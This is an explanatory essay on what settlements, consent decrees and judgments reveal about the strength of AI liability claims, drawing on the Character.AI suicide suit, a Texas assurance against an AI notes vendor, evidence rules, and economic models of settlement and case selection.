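# What settlements and consent decrees reveal about the merits of AI liability claims

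## What settlements, consent decrees and judgments each decide

An AI liability claim is a legal demand that the maker or operator of an AI system answer for harm, such as a death, a copied book or a false advertisement. In the United States, both private people and government bodies bring such claims. The government bodies are mainly the state attorneys general (each state's chief legal officer) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. Few lawsuits of any kind reach a verdict. Many end in an agreement in which the defendant pays money or promises to change its conduct, and the other side gives up the claim.

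A company can pay to settle a lawsuit without a court deciding whether it was at fault. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that speak as invented characters, in Florida in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle, with no finding on whether they were at fault. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, CNN) reports that the same defendants had settled four other cases. As of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets published by the app company Veisund.

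### Three questions inside the word "merits"

Lawyers call the strength of a claim its merits, and the word covers three questions. The question of fact is whether the events in the complaint happened. The question of law is whether those events, if they happened, amount to a wrong for which a court can order a remedy. The third question is a forecast of how likely the plaintiff was to win if the case had gone on.

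In an invented case, a father sues the maker of a homework chatbot. He alleges that the bot told his daughter, who has epilepsy, that she could stop taking her medicine, and that she stopped and had a seizure. Even if the chat logs confirm his account, he could lose, because the judge may decide that a chatbot's answers are speech and not a product, so the rules on defective products do not apply. With that question undecided, his lawyer might put the chance of winning at 30 percent. Now suppose the bot never gave the advice and the daughter is misremembering a web page. However, the company deliberately deleted its logs after the complaint arrived, the state's courts treat chatbots as products, and the judge will tell the jury that it may assume the logs would have hurt the company. The allegation is false, but the father's chance of winning may well be higher. A $200,000 payment from the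 company would look the same to outsiders in both versions.

A judgment, a court's own ruling that ends a case, answers some of these questions, but which ones depends on when it comes. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the start, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and considers only the law. If the judge refuses, the case continues, but the ruling still tells outsiders something about the law. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the Garcia suit in May 2025. As Moen recounts her order, she let most of the claims go forward, treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app but not about ideas expressed within it, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The order partly answered the legal questions but did not decide whether the app caused the boy's death.

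A trial decides the disputed facts, but a civil jury normally needs to find them only more likely true than not. A verdict for the defendant means that the plaintiff failed to prove the claim, which may still be true. A verdict is therefore strong evidence about what happened, though it can be wrong.

### The kinds of negotiated ending

A private settlement is a contract. The defendant usually pays, the plaintiff releases the claim, and neither has to publish the terms. Ordinarily no judge approves it. The plaintiff dismisses the suit "with prejudice", which means that the same plaintiff may not bring the same claim again. Because of that phrase, a settled case can look much like a lost one to newcomers reading the docket, the court's public list of filings. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can sue for breach of contract, or return to the original judge if that judge kept the power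 to enforce it.

The Garcia settlement followed this pattern but also needed court approval. The Florida court dismissed the case in January 2026, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) noted that the parties had 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause. The final dismissal came only on 15 October, after what the notice called "receipt of all required court approvals". Courts review settlements that give up the claims of children or of a dead person's estate because someone else is bargaining for them. Moen found that the plaintiff's notice in a related New York case described a "global settlement" that a California probate court had approved in July and a referee's approval of each individual settlement in October. These reviews protect the child or the estate from a bad bargain but do not decide whether the company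 did wrong. The terms of the Garcia settlement do not appear on the docket.

A class settlement binds a whole group of claimants, including people who never hired a lawyer, so a judge must approve it. In federal court, the judge must find it fair, reasonable and adequate. Class members receive notice and may object, and in most suits for money they may opt out and keep their own claims. Because the settlement needs court approval, the agreement and the total sum go on the public record, and the court commonly keeps the power to enforce the deal. In approval opinions, judges often discuss how strong the case was in order to compare the deal with the risks of a trial. They are estimating the chance of winning without having heard a full trial of the facts, so these opinions are not rulings on fault.

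A consent decree is a remedy that the two sides negotiate and a court enters as its own order. Older cases and statutes use "consent judgment" for much the same thing. Government plaintiffs use consent decrees most. The judge checks that the terms are lawful and reasonable, the decree is normally public, and a defendant who breaks it can be punished for contempt of court. In federal antitrust cases, which come with more publicity than most, the U.S. Code's *Judgments* section requires the government to file a proposed consent judgment with the court and publish it in the Federal Register at least 60 days before it takes effect. The government must also file and publish the public's comments and its responses to them.

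Agencies approve consent orders without a judge. At the FTC, the commissioners vote to accept a proposed agreement, publish it with a complaint describing what they have reason to believe the company did, take public comments for 30 days and then make the order final. If the company later violates the order, the government can seek civil penalties in federal court. Consent orders and consent decrees usually include a no-admission clause, which states that the defendant does not concede the allegations. Whether regulators should accept these clauses is disputed.

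State attorneys general have a lighter instrument, the assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a company's written promise about its future conduct. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, the company signs the assurance, the attorney general's consumer protection division accepts it, and it goes to a state district court for approval. The assurance is not an admission of any past violation. If the company later breaks it, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which suffices unless the company rebuts it. The state may reopen the matter at any time, and private people generally keep their own right to sue.

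Texas used this kind of assurance in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious errors that the software makes up) of less than one in 100,000. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the state called the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims "may have violated" its consumer law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reported, stressed that it had made no financial settlement. It also complained, in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, that the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the assurance. Texas could use words like "likely" and "may" because it never had to prove its case. The assurance settled what Pieces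 had to disclose but did not determine the software's real error rate.

### How the law limits the inference

American law generally limits what a settlement can be used to prove. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 (U.S. Code, 2023) bars either side from using a settlement or an offer to settle as proof for or against a disputed claim or its amount. If a second family sues the homework-chatbot company, the family's lawyer may not argue to the jury that the company must be at fault because it paid the father, and the company may not cite a small settlement as proof that his claim was weak.

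The drafters gave two reasons. The first is that a payment may come from "a desire for peace" rather than a belief that the other side is right. They added that this reason weakens as the offer grows relative to the claim: paying $5,000 to end a $10 million suit suggests a wish to avoid litigation more strongly than paying $9 million does. The second reason, which they found "more consistently impressive", is public policy. Courts want people to settle, and defendants would settle less if each payment could be used as evidence in the next case. A 2006 note applied both reasons to settlements with regulators, saying that a compromise "is not very probative of the defendant's guilt" and that admitting it in a later criminal case could discourage defendants from settling.

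Rule 408 bars only that use. A lawyer may still use a settlement to show, for instance, that a witness is biased or that a defendant had been warned. The 2006 note cites United States v. Austin, a criminal case in which the court allowed evidence of the defendant's earlier settlement with the FTC because it showed he was on notice that similar conduct was wrongful. A lawyer could likewise use an AI company's settlement to show what the company knew by a certain date.

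The law of preclusion, which governs what parties may argue again after a case ends, supports the same conclusion. A consent judgment ordinarily has the effect of claim preclusion, which stops the same parties from bringing the same claim twice, but not of issue preclusion, which stops a party from reopening a particular question of fact or law even in a different suit. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) explained why in *Arizona v. California*. The Quechan Tribe had accepted $15 million from the United States in 1983 in a dispute over reservation land, and several states later argued that by taking the money the Tribe had given up its title. But the Tribe had sued on two incompatible theories, and the payment was consistent with either. One was that the government had taken the land and so owned it, and the other was that the government was trespassing on land the Tribe still owned. The Court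 found the judgment "too opaque to serve as a foundation for issue preclusion", since that doctrine applies only to questions that a court has actually heard and decided. Parties can agree to be bound on an issue, but they have to make that intention clear.

The Supreme Court relied on an older tax case, United States v. International Building Co., in which a company had settled with the tax authorities after filing for bankruptcy. In 1953 the justices could not tell whether that agreement was "based on the merits or on some collateral consideration". The same question arises with Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy protection days before the final dismissal of the Garcia suit. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported. The parties had reached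 an agreement in principle nine months before the filing. Only they know how much the company's finances and the strength of the families' claims each shaped that agreement.

Antitrust law has an explicit rule on this point. When the United States wins an antitrust judgment, private victims who sue the same defendant for triple damages may use it as prima facie evidence of the violation. Section 5(a) of the Clayton Act, now in the U.S. Code, makes an exception for "consent judgments or decrees entered before any testimony has been taken". Zwisler writes in a paper for the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, that private follow-on suits are inevitable after the government files such a case, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers would rather wait for its result. Few defendants would sign a decree that gave all those plaintiffs evidence, so the exception gives defendants a strong reason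 to settle before the first witness testifies, which also spares the government the cost of a trial. A note to the U.S. Code's *Compromise and Offers to Compromise* rule also describes section 5 as recognising the "inconclusive and compromise nature" of judgments that rest on no-contest pleas. Section 5(a) does not apply to a chatbot injury suit because it covers only antitrust cases.

### Why a forecaster may still use what a jury may not

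Much of the justification for these court rules is unrelated to whether a settlement is informative. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A settlement will often meet that test, though only narrowly. The drafters made a similar point about Rule 407, which excludes evidence that a defendant made its product safer after an accident. They wrote that the weakness of the inference of fault would not by itself justify exclusion, "as the inference is still a possible one". Their main reason for the rule was to encourage repairs.

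The forecaster's position also differs from the jury's. Jurors will hear witnesses and see the chat logs, and news of a payment might distract them from that better evidence. Someone judging a settled case from outside will usually never see it. Preclusion either bars a party from arguing a point again or doesn't, whereas a forecaster can move an estimate from 40 percent to 43. The observation by Rule 408's drafters that people pay for reasons other than fault still applies outside court. One fair objection is that defendants will stop paying, the harm Rule 408 exists to prevent, if everyone outside court treats payment as a confession. A forecaster can avoid this problem by not reading too much into settlements.

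Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, shows how to find that weight. It is easiest in odds. Say a forecaster reads a complaint and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the facts alleged are true. The prior odds are then 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 100 true complaints of this kind end in a paid settlement and that 60 of every 100 false ones do too. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the event happens when the claim is sound than when it is not, here 80/60, or 4/3. Then:

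updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 2/3 × 4/3 = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 are a probability of 8/17, or about 47 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 complaints, 40 are true and 32 of those settle, while 60 are false and 36 of those settle. So about 47 percent of the settled complaints (32 of 68) are true. The settlement has raised the estimate by seven points, from 40 percent.

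If juries found for the plaintiff in 70 of every 100 true cases and 20 of every 100 false ones, a win for the plaintiff would be 3.5 times as likely in a true case as in a false one. Such a win would raise a 40 percent estimate that the claim is true to 70 percent. If true and false complaints settled equally often, news of a settlement should not change the estimate.

The word "sound" has to keep one meaning throughout the calculation, because the same payment can have a different ratio for each of the three questions. In the version of the homework-chatbot case with the deleted logs, the company pays because it expects to lose, although the bot never gave the advice. The payment is good evidence that the father would probably have won, but poor evidence that the bot gave the advice. The same is probably true in real cases, since a defendant deciding whether to pay looks first at the likely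 cost of a trial and considers the truth of the allegations only as one of the things that affect that cost.

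## Why parties settle and what sets the price

A trial costs both sides money whoever wins, and a settlement lets them split the savings from avoiding one. In the early 1970s the American scholars William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner built a simple theory of settlement on that fact. It compares the least a plaintiff would accept with the most a defendant would pay.

### The bargaining range

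Call the plaintiff's chance of winning P, the sum the court would then award J, and her cost of going to trial Cp. On average a trial brings her P × J and costs her Cp. If she cares only about the average result (economists call such a person risk-neutral), she will turn down any offer below this floor:

floor = P × J − Cp

The defendant would lose P × J on average, and would spend Cd on lawyers and experts whatever the verdict. The most it should pay to avoid a trial is therefore:

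ceiling = P × J + Cd

A settlement is possible when the floor is no higher than the ceiling. If the two sides agree on P and J, those terms cancel and the condition becomes −Cp ≤ Cd, which always holds because trials cost money. The bargaining range, meaning all the prices that both sides prefer to a trial, is then exactly as wide as their two trial costs added together. If they disagree about the odds, with the plaintiff believing Pp and the defendant Pd, the condition is:

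(Pp − Pd) × J ≤ Cp + Cd

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, also subtract the cost of negotiating the settlement from the right-hand side. They note that a bargaining range makes a deal possible but does not guarantee one.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, works through a claim for $100,000. The plaintiff thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning and a trial would cost her $20,000, so she will accept no less than $50,000. The defendant puts her chance at 50 percent and would spend $25,000 on a trial, so he will pay up to $75,000, and they can settle for any amount in between. If he put her chance at only 20 percent, he would pay no more than $45,000 and they could not settle. Her confidence alone does not cause the trial, because if he had shared it, they would have settled for more.

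The condition depends on the gap between the two estimates, not on how high they are. In this model, two sides who agree that a claim is hopeless settle as readily as two who agree that it is nearly certain to win, provided the plaintiff would go to trial. An outsider who wants to infer P from a settlement therefore has to look at the price.

### One price, several probabilities

Suppose $10 million is at stake, a trial would cost each side $1 million, and both sides put the chance of liability at 30 percent. The plaintiff's floor is $3 million minus $1 million, or $2 million, and the defendant's ceiling is $3 million plus $1 million, or $4 million. If the two sides bargain equally well, they might settle at the midpoint, $3 million. An outsider who divided that price by the stake would correctly infer that both sides put the chance of liability at 30 percent.

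Suppose instead that the plaintiff's chance of winning is only 10 percent, but a public trial would cost the defendant a further $4 million in lost customers, even if it won. The plaintiff's floor is $1 million minus $1 million, or zero. The defendant's ceiling is $1 million plus $1 million plus $4 million, or $6 million. The midpoint is again $3 million, and dividing it by the $10 million at stake gives 30 percent, three times the true chance.

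Many other combinations lead to the same price (all sums are in millions of dollars):

| Chance of liability | Defendant's extra loss from a trial | Plaintiff's extra loss from a trial | Floor | Ceiling | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The midpoint of the settlement range rises by fifty cents for each extra dollar the defendant would lose by going to trial and falls by fifty cents for each extra dollar the plaintiff would lose.

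A settlement's price rules out some estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose a win at trial would bring her $10 million and each side would spend $1 million on legal fees. If she is risk-neutral and accepts $3 million, she must have thought a trial was worth no more than that to her, so she put her chance at 40 percent or less. A defendant who pays $3 million must have expected a trial to cost at least that much. If its only losses would have been the verdict and its legal fees, it put her chance at 20 percent or more. But if a public trial would have cost it another $2 million, it might have paid $3 million on a claim it thought worthless. Outsiders can rarely measure that extra loss.

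The midpoint is only a guess about how people bargain. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, argue that it is too generous to plaintiffs. The plaintiff's only leverage is her threat to continue the case, and the defendant can neutralize it by answering every demand with an offer just above the least she would accept. On that view, the 30 percent claim settles near $2 million and the 10 percent claim for almost nothing, whatever a public trial would cost the defendant. But they assume that the defendant loses nothing when talks drag on, which is a poor description of a company that faces bad headlines every week or plans to sell shares soon.

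### Risk, legal bills and haste

Most people would rather have a sure $1 million than a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. Such people are risk-averse, and the sure sum that they value as highly as a gamble is its certainty equivalent. For small gambles a standard approximation is:

certainty equivalent ≈ average outcome − ½ × A × variance

Here A measures how much the person dislikes risk, and the variance of a trial is P × (1 − P) × J². One common assumption sets A at 1 divided by the person's wealth, so a richer person is less averse to the same gamble. Take a claimant with $500,000 in savings, an even chance of winning $100,000 and trial costs of $10,000. Her risk-neutral floor is $40,000. The variance is 2.5 billion, so the correction is half of 2.5 billion divided by 500,000, or $2,500, which lowers her floor to $37,500. The exact calculation gives about $37,700.

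The approximation fails when the gamble is large compared with the person's wealth. For a family worth $2 million with the 30 percent claim for $10 million, it puts the floor at minus $3.25 million, meaning they would pay that much to escape their own lawsuit. The exact calculation, on the same assumption about risk, gives a floor of about $50,000, where a risk-neutral plaintiff would insist on $2 million. For a company worth $100 million, the same gamble raises the ceiling only from $4 million to about $4.1 million. The midpoint therefore drops from $3 million to about $2.1 million. Such a family could sensibly accept $3 million for a claim with a 67 percent chance of success. Risk aversion makes settlement more likely, as Shavell notes, and when an injured person faces a large company it also lowers the price relative to the claim's strength.

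Unequal trial costs can raise or lower the settlement price. If a trial in the 30 percent case cost the defendant $3 million and the plaintiff still only $1 million, the settlement range would be $2 million to $6 million, with a midpoint of $4 million. A settlement at the midpoint includes half the difference in trial costs. This may matter in chatbot cases, because the company holds the conversation logs and has to search them.

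In American injury cases, the plaintiff's lawyer usually works for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers. Shavell explains that such a lawyer has too strong an incentive to settle, because she bears all the trial costs but collects only part of the winnings. In the 30 percent case, a lawyer with a one-third share expects a $1 million fee from a trial that costs her $1 million, so any settlement leaves her better off than going to trial. Her client, who pays none of the costs, should hold out for $3 million. The client has the final say but usually relies on the lawyer's advice, which lowers the settlement price.

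A plaintiff who needs money soon will also take less. Suppose the trial is two years away and the family is borrowing at 20 percent a year to pay for care. If a trial would be worth $2 million to them then, it is worth about $1.4 million today. The company also gains by paying later, but if it can borrow at 8 percent, the most it would pay today falls only from $4 million to about $3.4 million. The midpoint drops from $3 million to about $2.4 million, although nothing about the claim has changed.

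### Share sales and publicity

A company about to sell shares or raise money from investors may be in more of a hurry to settle than the plaintiff. If an open lawsuit makes investors pay 0.4 percent less in a $1 billion share sale, the company loses $4 million. It would pay up to $4 million more to settle before the sale, and a plaintiff who knows the sale date can ask for part of that. The discount partly reflects the merits, since investors should pay less when a claim looks likely to succeed. But they may also overreact to a weak claim that they cannot assess.

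Publicity works similarly, but it matters to both sides. Shavell describes a firm that pays extra to keep a product defect out of the news. A victim may also want privacy if the facts are embarrassing, and will then accept less. Other plaintiffs want the company to face public scrutiny, which raises the minimum they will accept and can rule out a settlement. A company may also fear that losing one case will bring more like it, and so be willing to pay even more to settle.

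Extra money paid for silence can be evidence that the allegations are true, even where the plaintiff would probably have lost on the law. A company whose internal emails show that it knew of a danger has more to lose from a public trial than one whose emails don't, so it has reason to pay more to avoid one. But an innocent company may also pay to avoid losing customers during three weeks of testimony about a child's death, and the two payments look alike from outside.

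### Insurance

The defendant in these examples pays with its own money. Often an insurer pays instead and decides whether to settle, considering only its own losses. In another of Shavell's examples, the claim is for $100,000 with an even chance of success, and the defendant's policy pays up to $70,000 plus $10,000 of legal costs. An uninsured defendant would settle for up to $60,000. The insurer would pay at most $45,000 to settle, because it can lose no more than $70,000 on the verdict. The insured defendant pays only the amount above $70,000, so it would accept a settlement of up to $85,000.

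Courts in many places have responded by imposing a duty to settle, which requires the insurer to negotiate as if it would bear the whole verdict. In the example, that puts the ceiling back at $60,000. An insurer that wrongly refuses a reasonable offer within the policy limit can end up owing the full verdict, so plaintiffs' lawyers like to make offers at exactly the limit. An insurer that respects the duty should accept $70,000 whenever the chance of liability is 60 percent or more. If the defendant has no other money, a plaintiff with a 60 percent claim and one with a 95 percent claim may both settle for $70,000. A payment at the policy limit is thus a sign of a fairly strong claim, but it doesn't show how strong the claim is. A defendant with little insurance and few assets also lowers the price of good claims. Someone with a 90 percent chance of winning $10 million from a company that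 could pay only $2 million will settle for $2 million or less.

The largest AI developers seem to carry little insurance for the risks they face. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another person said that figure was much too high, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. EconoFact, an economics publication, notes that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds, and that insurers lack reliable data for pricing AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) presents the investor money as a substitute for insurance, since insurers will not cover the risks in full.

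These companies already expect to pay most of any large settlement themselves, so insurance policies that exclude AI losses would change little about who pays. Their settlements reflect their own fears about trials, publicity and investors more than an insurer's calculations.

An exclusion could matter much more to a small developer, or to a hospital or shop that uses someone else's AI and relies on an ordinary business policy. The insurer would no longer pay the claim or have a duty to settle it. If the business had plenty of money, the most it would pay to settle could rise, as in the example where the uninsured defendant would pay $60,000 and the insurer $45,000. If it had little, the plaintiff could collect little, and a sound claim might settle for a small sum or never reach a lawyer. General liability policies commonly cover harm that happens during the policy year, so even if an exclusion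 were added in 2026, a claim over a 2024 death would ordinarily fall under the earlier policy. Exclusions also give plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to attribute the harm to bad supervision or poor staff training, which an insurer may still cover, and to play down the AI in their complaints.

### Claims that are not worth trying

In the 10 percent case the plaintiff's floor was zero. With a 5 percent chance of winning, she would expect to lose $500,000 by going to trial, and a defendant who knew that could refuse to pay and wait for her to give up. Her threat to go to trial is credible only if her expected judgment exceeds her remaining costs. Defendants still sometimes pay plaintiffs who fail this test, and economists have several explanations.

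*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) gives the simplest example of why a defendant would settle a weak claim. A plaintiff has a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs her $25, a trial would cost her another $100, and answering the suit would cost the defendant $200. Both sides know she would never go to trial for an expected $10. But if the defendant ignores the suit, the court awards her $1,000 by default, and if he fights, she drops the case only after he has spent $200. If she offers to settle for $180, paying is his cheapest choice.

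In another of their examples, a plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning $300, and a trial would cost her $250 and the defendant $200. She would not go to trial either, because her expected winnings of $210 are less than her costs, but she too can get a settlement of up to $200. A settlement close to the defendant's trial costs is therefore equally consistent with a hopeless claim and a good small one.

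The theory depends on the defendant having no cheap way to end the suit. The usual way is a motion to dismiss, but Rosenberg and Shavell observe that a skilled lawyer can often write a complaint that survives one, after which the defendant has to pay for gathering evidence. When Judge Conway refused to dismiss the Garcia suit, the companies faced that cost, which gave them a reason to settle even if they expected to win.

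Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, proposed that defendants may also pay because they cannot tell which plaintiffs are bluffing. In an example from Shavell's textbook, nine in ten plaintiffs have lost 100 and would go to trial at a cost of 30, while one in ten has lost only 20 and would not. A trial costs the defendant 25 on top of the judgment. If the defendant offers nothing, nine in ten plaintiffs go to trial, at an average cost to the defendant of 112.5 per plaintiff. It is cheaper to offer everyone 70, which is what a plaintiff who lost 100 would keep after paying for a trial, so the bluffers collect 70 too. If bluffers make up more than 44 percent of the plaintiffs, the defendant does better to offer nothing. The payment here is almost three times the defendant's trial costs, so a settlement well above legal costs does not rule out a bluff. Bebchuk also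 showed that weak suits hurt plaintiffs with good claims, because defendants lower their offers to everybody and more of those plaintiffs end up at trial.

Bebchuk's later paper, *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996), relies on litigation costs arriving in stages. Suppose the expected judgment is 100 and a trial costs each side 140, half now and half later. A plaintiff who has already spent the first 70 will spend another 70 to win 100, so her threat is credible, and a defendant who foresees this may pay at the start. Schwartz and Wickelgren reply that the defendant need offer only 30 at the later stage, because that is her net gain from continuing. Since 30 does not cover the first 70, they argue, she should never sue.

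They also argue that defendants can use the same tactic. In their example, the defendant can threaten a defence that would cost each side 140, again in two stages, and reduce the claim's value by 100. A claim worth 300 then settles for 60, and one worth 200 settles for nothing. If they are right, a tiny settlement or a dropped case is weak evidence that the claim was bad. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists other ways a claim not worth trying can bring in money, including the chance that new evidence will improve it and a lawyer already on retainer.

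Several things limit nuisance suits. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, as in England, the defendant in the $1,000 case could fight, recover his $200 in defence costs and pay nothing. Most American cases don't follow this rule. A company that faces many similar suits can also spread its defence costs across them. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine 1,000 suits with $20,000 of shared preparation and $50 of separate work on each, which brings the average defence cost down to $70. If the money and trouble of filing a suit come to more than $70, nobody files one for its nuisance value.

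A company can also refuse to pay weak claims as a matter of policy. Paying $180 to each of ten nuisance plaintiffs costs $1,800, while fighting the first costs $200 and may deter the other nine. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, assumes that people sue only if they expect a settlement larger than their pretrial costs, and plaintiffs with weak claims expect nothing from a company known never to pay them. The policy cannot deter a plaintiff who would go to trial. A payment from a company with that reputation is therefore better evidence that the plaintiff's threat to go to trial was credible than the same payment from a company that pays everyone.

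A policy of refusing to settle is hard to keep, because in each separate case paying is still cheaper than fighting. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed a legal remedy: a defendant could choose in advance to make any settlement of a suit unenforceable, so that no one would sue just to get one. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objects that this would miss many frivolous suits and block legitimate small ones. A plaintiff with a 70 percent chance of winning $300 would get nothing if a trial cost more than the $210 she could expect to win.

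## Which disputes settle and which reach trial

A claim goes to trial when the award the plaintiff expects exceeds the award the defendant expects by more than the two sides would save by settling. Some claims produce a disagreement that large far more often than others, so neither the claims that go to trial nor the ones that settle are representative of all claims. If mostly close cases go to trial, the settled ones are a mixture of clear winners and clear losers, but if mostly weak cases do, a settled claim was probably strong. Economists have modeled both possibilities, and the choice between the models depends on what each side knows.

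### Close cases and clear ones

Most later work on which disputes reach trial starts from Priest and Klein (1984), *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The court finds for the plaintiff in every dispute at or beyond a point called the decision standard, and for the defendant in all the others, so an observer who knew all the facts would put the plaintiff's chance of winning at either 0 or 100 percent. The parties know where the standard lies, but each misjudges the position of their dispute by some random amount, so they can only estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning.

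Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, illustrate the idea with a road accident in which the driver is liable if she was going faster than 30 miles per hour. She remembers her last glance at the speedometer, the injured man saw the car coming, and they share much of the other evidence, so their estimates of her speed will be similar but not identical. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 miles per hour, so that about two estimates in three fall within 5 miles per hour of the truth. A party whose best estimate is exactly 30 puts the chance of liability at 50 percent. A party whose best estimate is 25 puts it at 16 percent, because the driver is liable only if that estimate is more than 5 miles per hour too low.

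In each row below, the injured man's estimate is 5 miles per hour higher than the driver's:

| His estimate (mph) | Her estimate (mph) | His chance of winning, in his view | His chance of winning, in her view | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 |
| 35 | 30 | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| 30 | 25 | 50% | 16% | 34 |
| 25 | 20 | 16% | 2% | 14 |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

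If $10 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $1 million, they go to trial only when the plaintiff rates its chance of winning more than 20 points higher than the defendant does. Suppose they disagree by 5 miles per hour about the defendant's speed. At the speed limit, that disagreement creates a 34-point gap and they go to trial, while two standard deviations away it creates a 2-point gap and they settle. Klerman and Lee trace the whole selection effect to this difference. It arises because most of the area under a bell curve is near the middle, so moving an estimate by 5 miles per hour shifts a large part of that area across the limit when the estimate is near it, and almost none when the estimate is far away.

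Priest and Klein could instead have given each claim a true probability of success and let the parties misjudge it. Klerman and Lee suggest they did not because errors in estimating a probability can't always be symmetrical. If a claim's true chance is 2 percent, a party can overestimate it by 5 points but can't underestimate it by 5, since nobody can estimate a chance of minus 3 percent.

In this model, even a dispute exactly on the standard settles more often than not. Half the time the driver is more pessimistic than the injured man, so they have no reason to go to trial. But nearly all trials come from disputes close to the standard, so an outsider learns little about a claim's merits from the fact that it settled. Suppose that 60 of every 100 claims would win at trial, that 10 of the 100 go to trial, and that plaintiffs win 5 of those. The 90 settled claims then include 55 that would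 have won. Learning that a claim had settled would raise an outsider's estimate of its chance of winning only from 60 percent to 61. The settlement amount would be much more useful, since a driver who was doing 50 pays nearly the full claim and one who was doing 15 pays little.

### The five hypotheses

Priest and Klein did not write that plaintiffs win half of all trials, though people often remember them for that idea. They supported their argument with graphs and simulations but did not make clear exactly what they were claiming, so later scholars had to work it out. Klerman and Lee separate five hypotheses. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved some of them in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, 32 years after the original article.

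| Hypothesis | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trial Selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved, and true in nearly every other model |
| Fifty-Percent Limit | As the parties predict more accurately, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50 percent, if the stakes are equal | Proved, but only as a limit |
| Fifty-Percent Bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True for some distributions of disputes and not for others |
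| Asymmetric Stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | Proved, but only as a limit |
| No Inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the quality of claims | False under a wide range of plausible assumptions |

A hypothetical set of accidents shows where the 50 percent comes from. Suppose people bring 900 claims against drivers who were going between 15 and 45 miles per hour where the limit was 30. Claims become steadily more common as speed rises, from none at 15 to 30 per mile per hour at the limit and 60 at the top speed. Of the 900 drivers, 675 were speeding, so plaintiffs would win 75 percent of the claims if all of them went to trial. If only the claims within 10 miles per hour of the limit go to trial, plaintiffs win 400 out of 600, or 67 percent. If both sides judge their cases so accurately that only claims within 1 mile per hour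 of the limit go to trial, plaintiffs win 31 out of 60, or 52 percent. The rate approaches 50 percent because a narrow enough range around the limit has about as many claims just above it as just below it, however the full set of claims is distributed.

Priest and Klein's hypothesis predicts that the plaintiff win rate at trial approaches 50 percent as the parties' predictions approach perfect accuracy. No court can reach that limit, because if the parties predicted perfectly, every dispute would settle and there would be no trials to count. Priest and Klein thought that American courts came close, because only about 1 percent of cases reached trial and they took the other 99 percent to be settlements. But judges end many cases by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and at 20 percent or less in many other countries, which implies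 that parties often misjudge their cases badly. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman, 2019) found that plaintiffs won almost 70 percent of the federal civil cases that courts decided in the third quarter of 1985 and only about 30 percent of those decided in 2017. These figures include decisions without a trial, so they don't directly test the hypothesis, but they fit poorly with a natural rate of 50 percent.

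Accurate predictions alone do not produce a 50 percent win rate either. Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, showed that the parties' errors also have to be balanced in a particular way. Suppose both sides judge 980 of 1,000 disputes perfectly, but in the other 20 each side is sure it will win and the defendant is usually right. Those 20 go to trial and plaintiffs win 4. If the parties improve until only 5 such disputes are left, plaintiffs win 1 of the 5. The win rate stays at 20 percent however rare the mistakes become. Gelbach also showed that selection can push the win rate away from 50 percent, and that most claims can be good overall while most of those at trial are bad.

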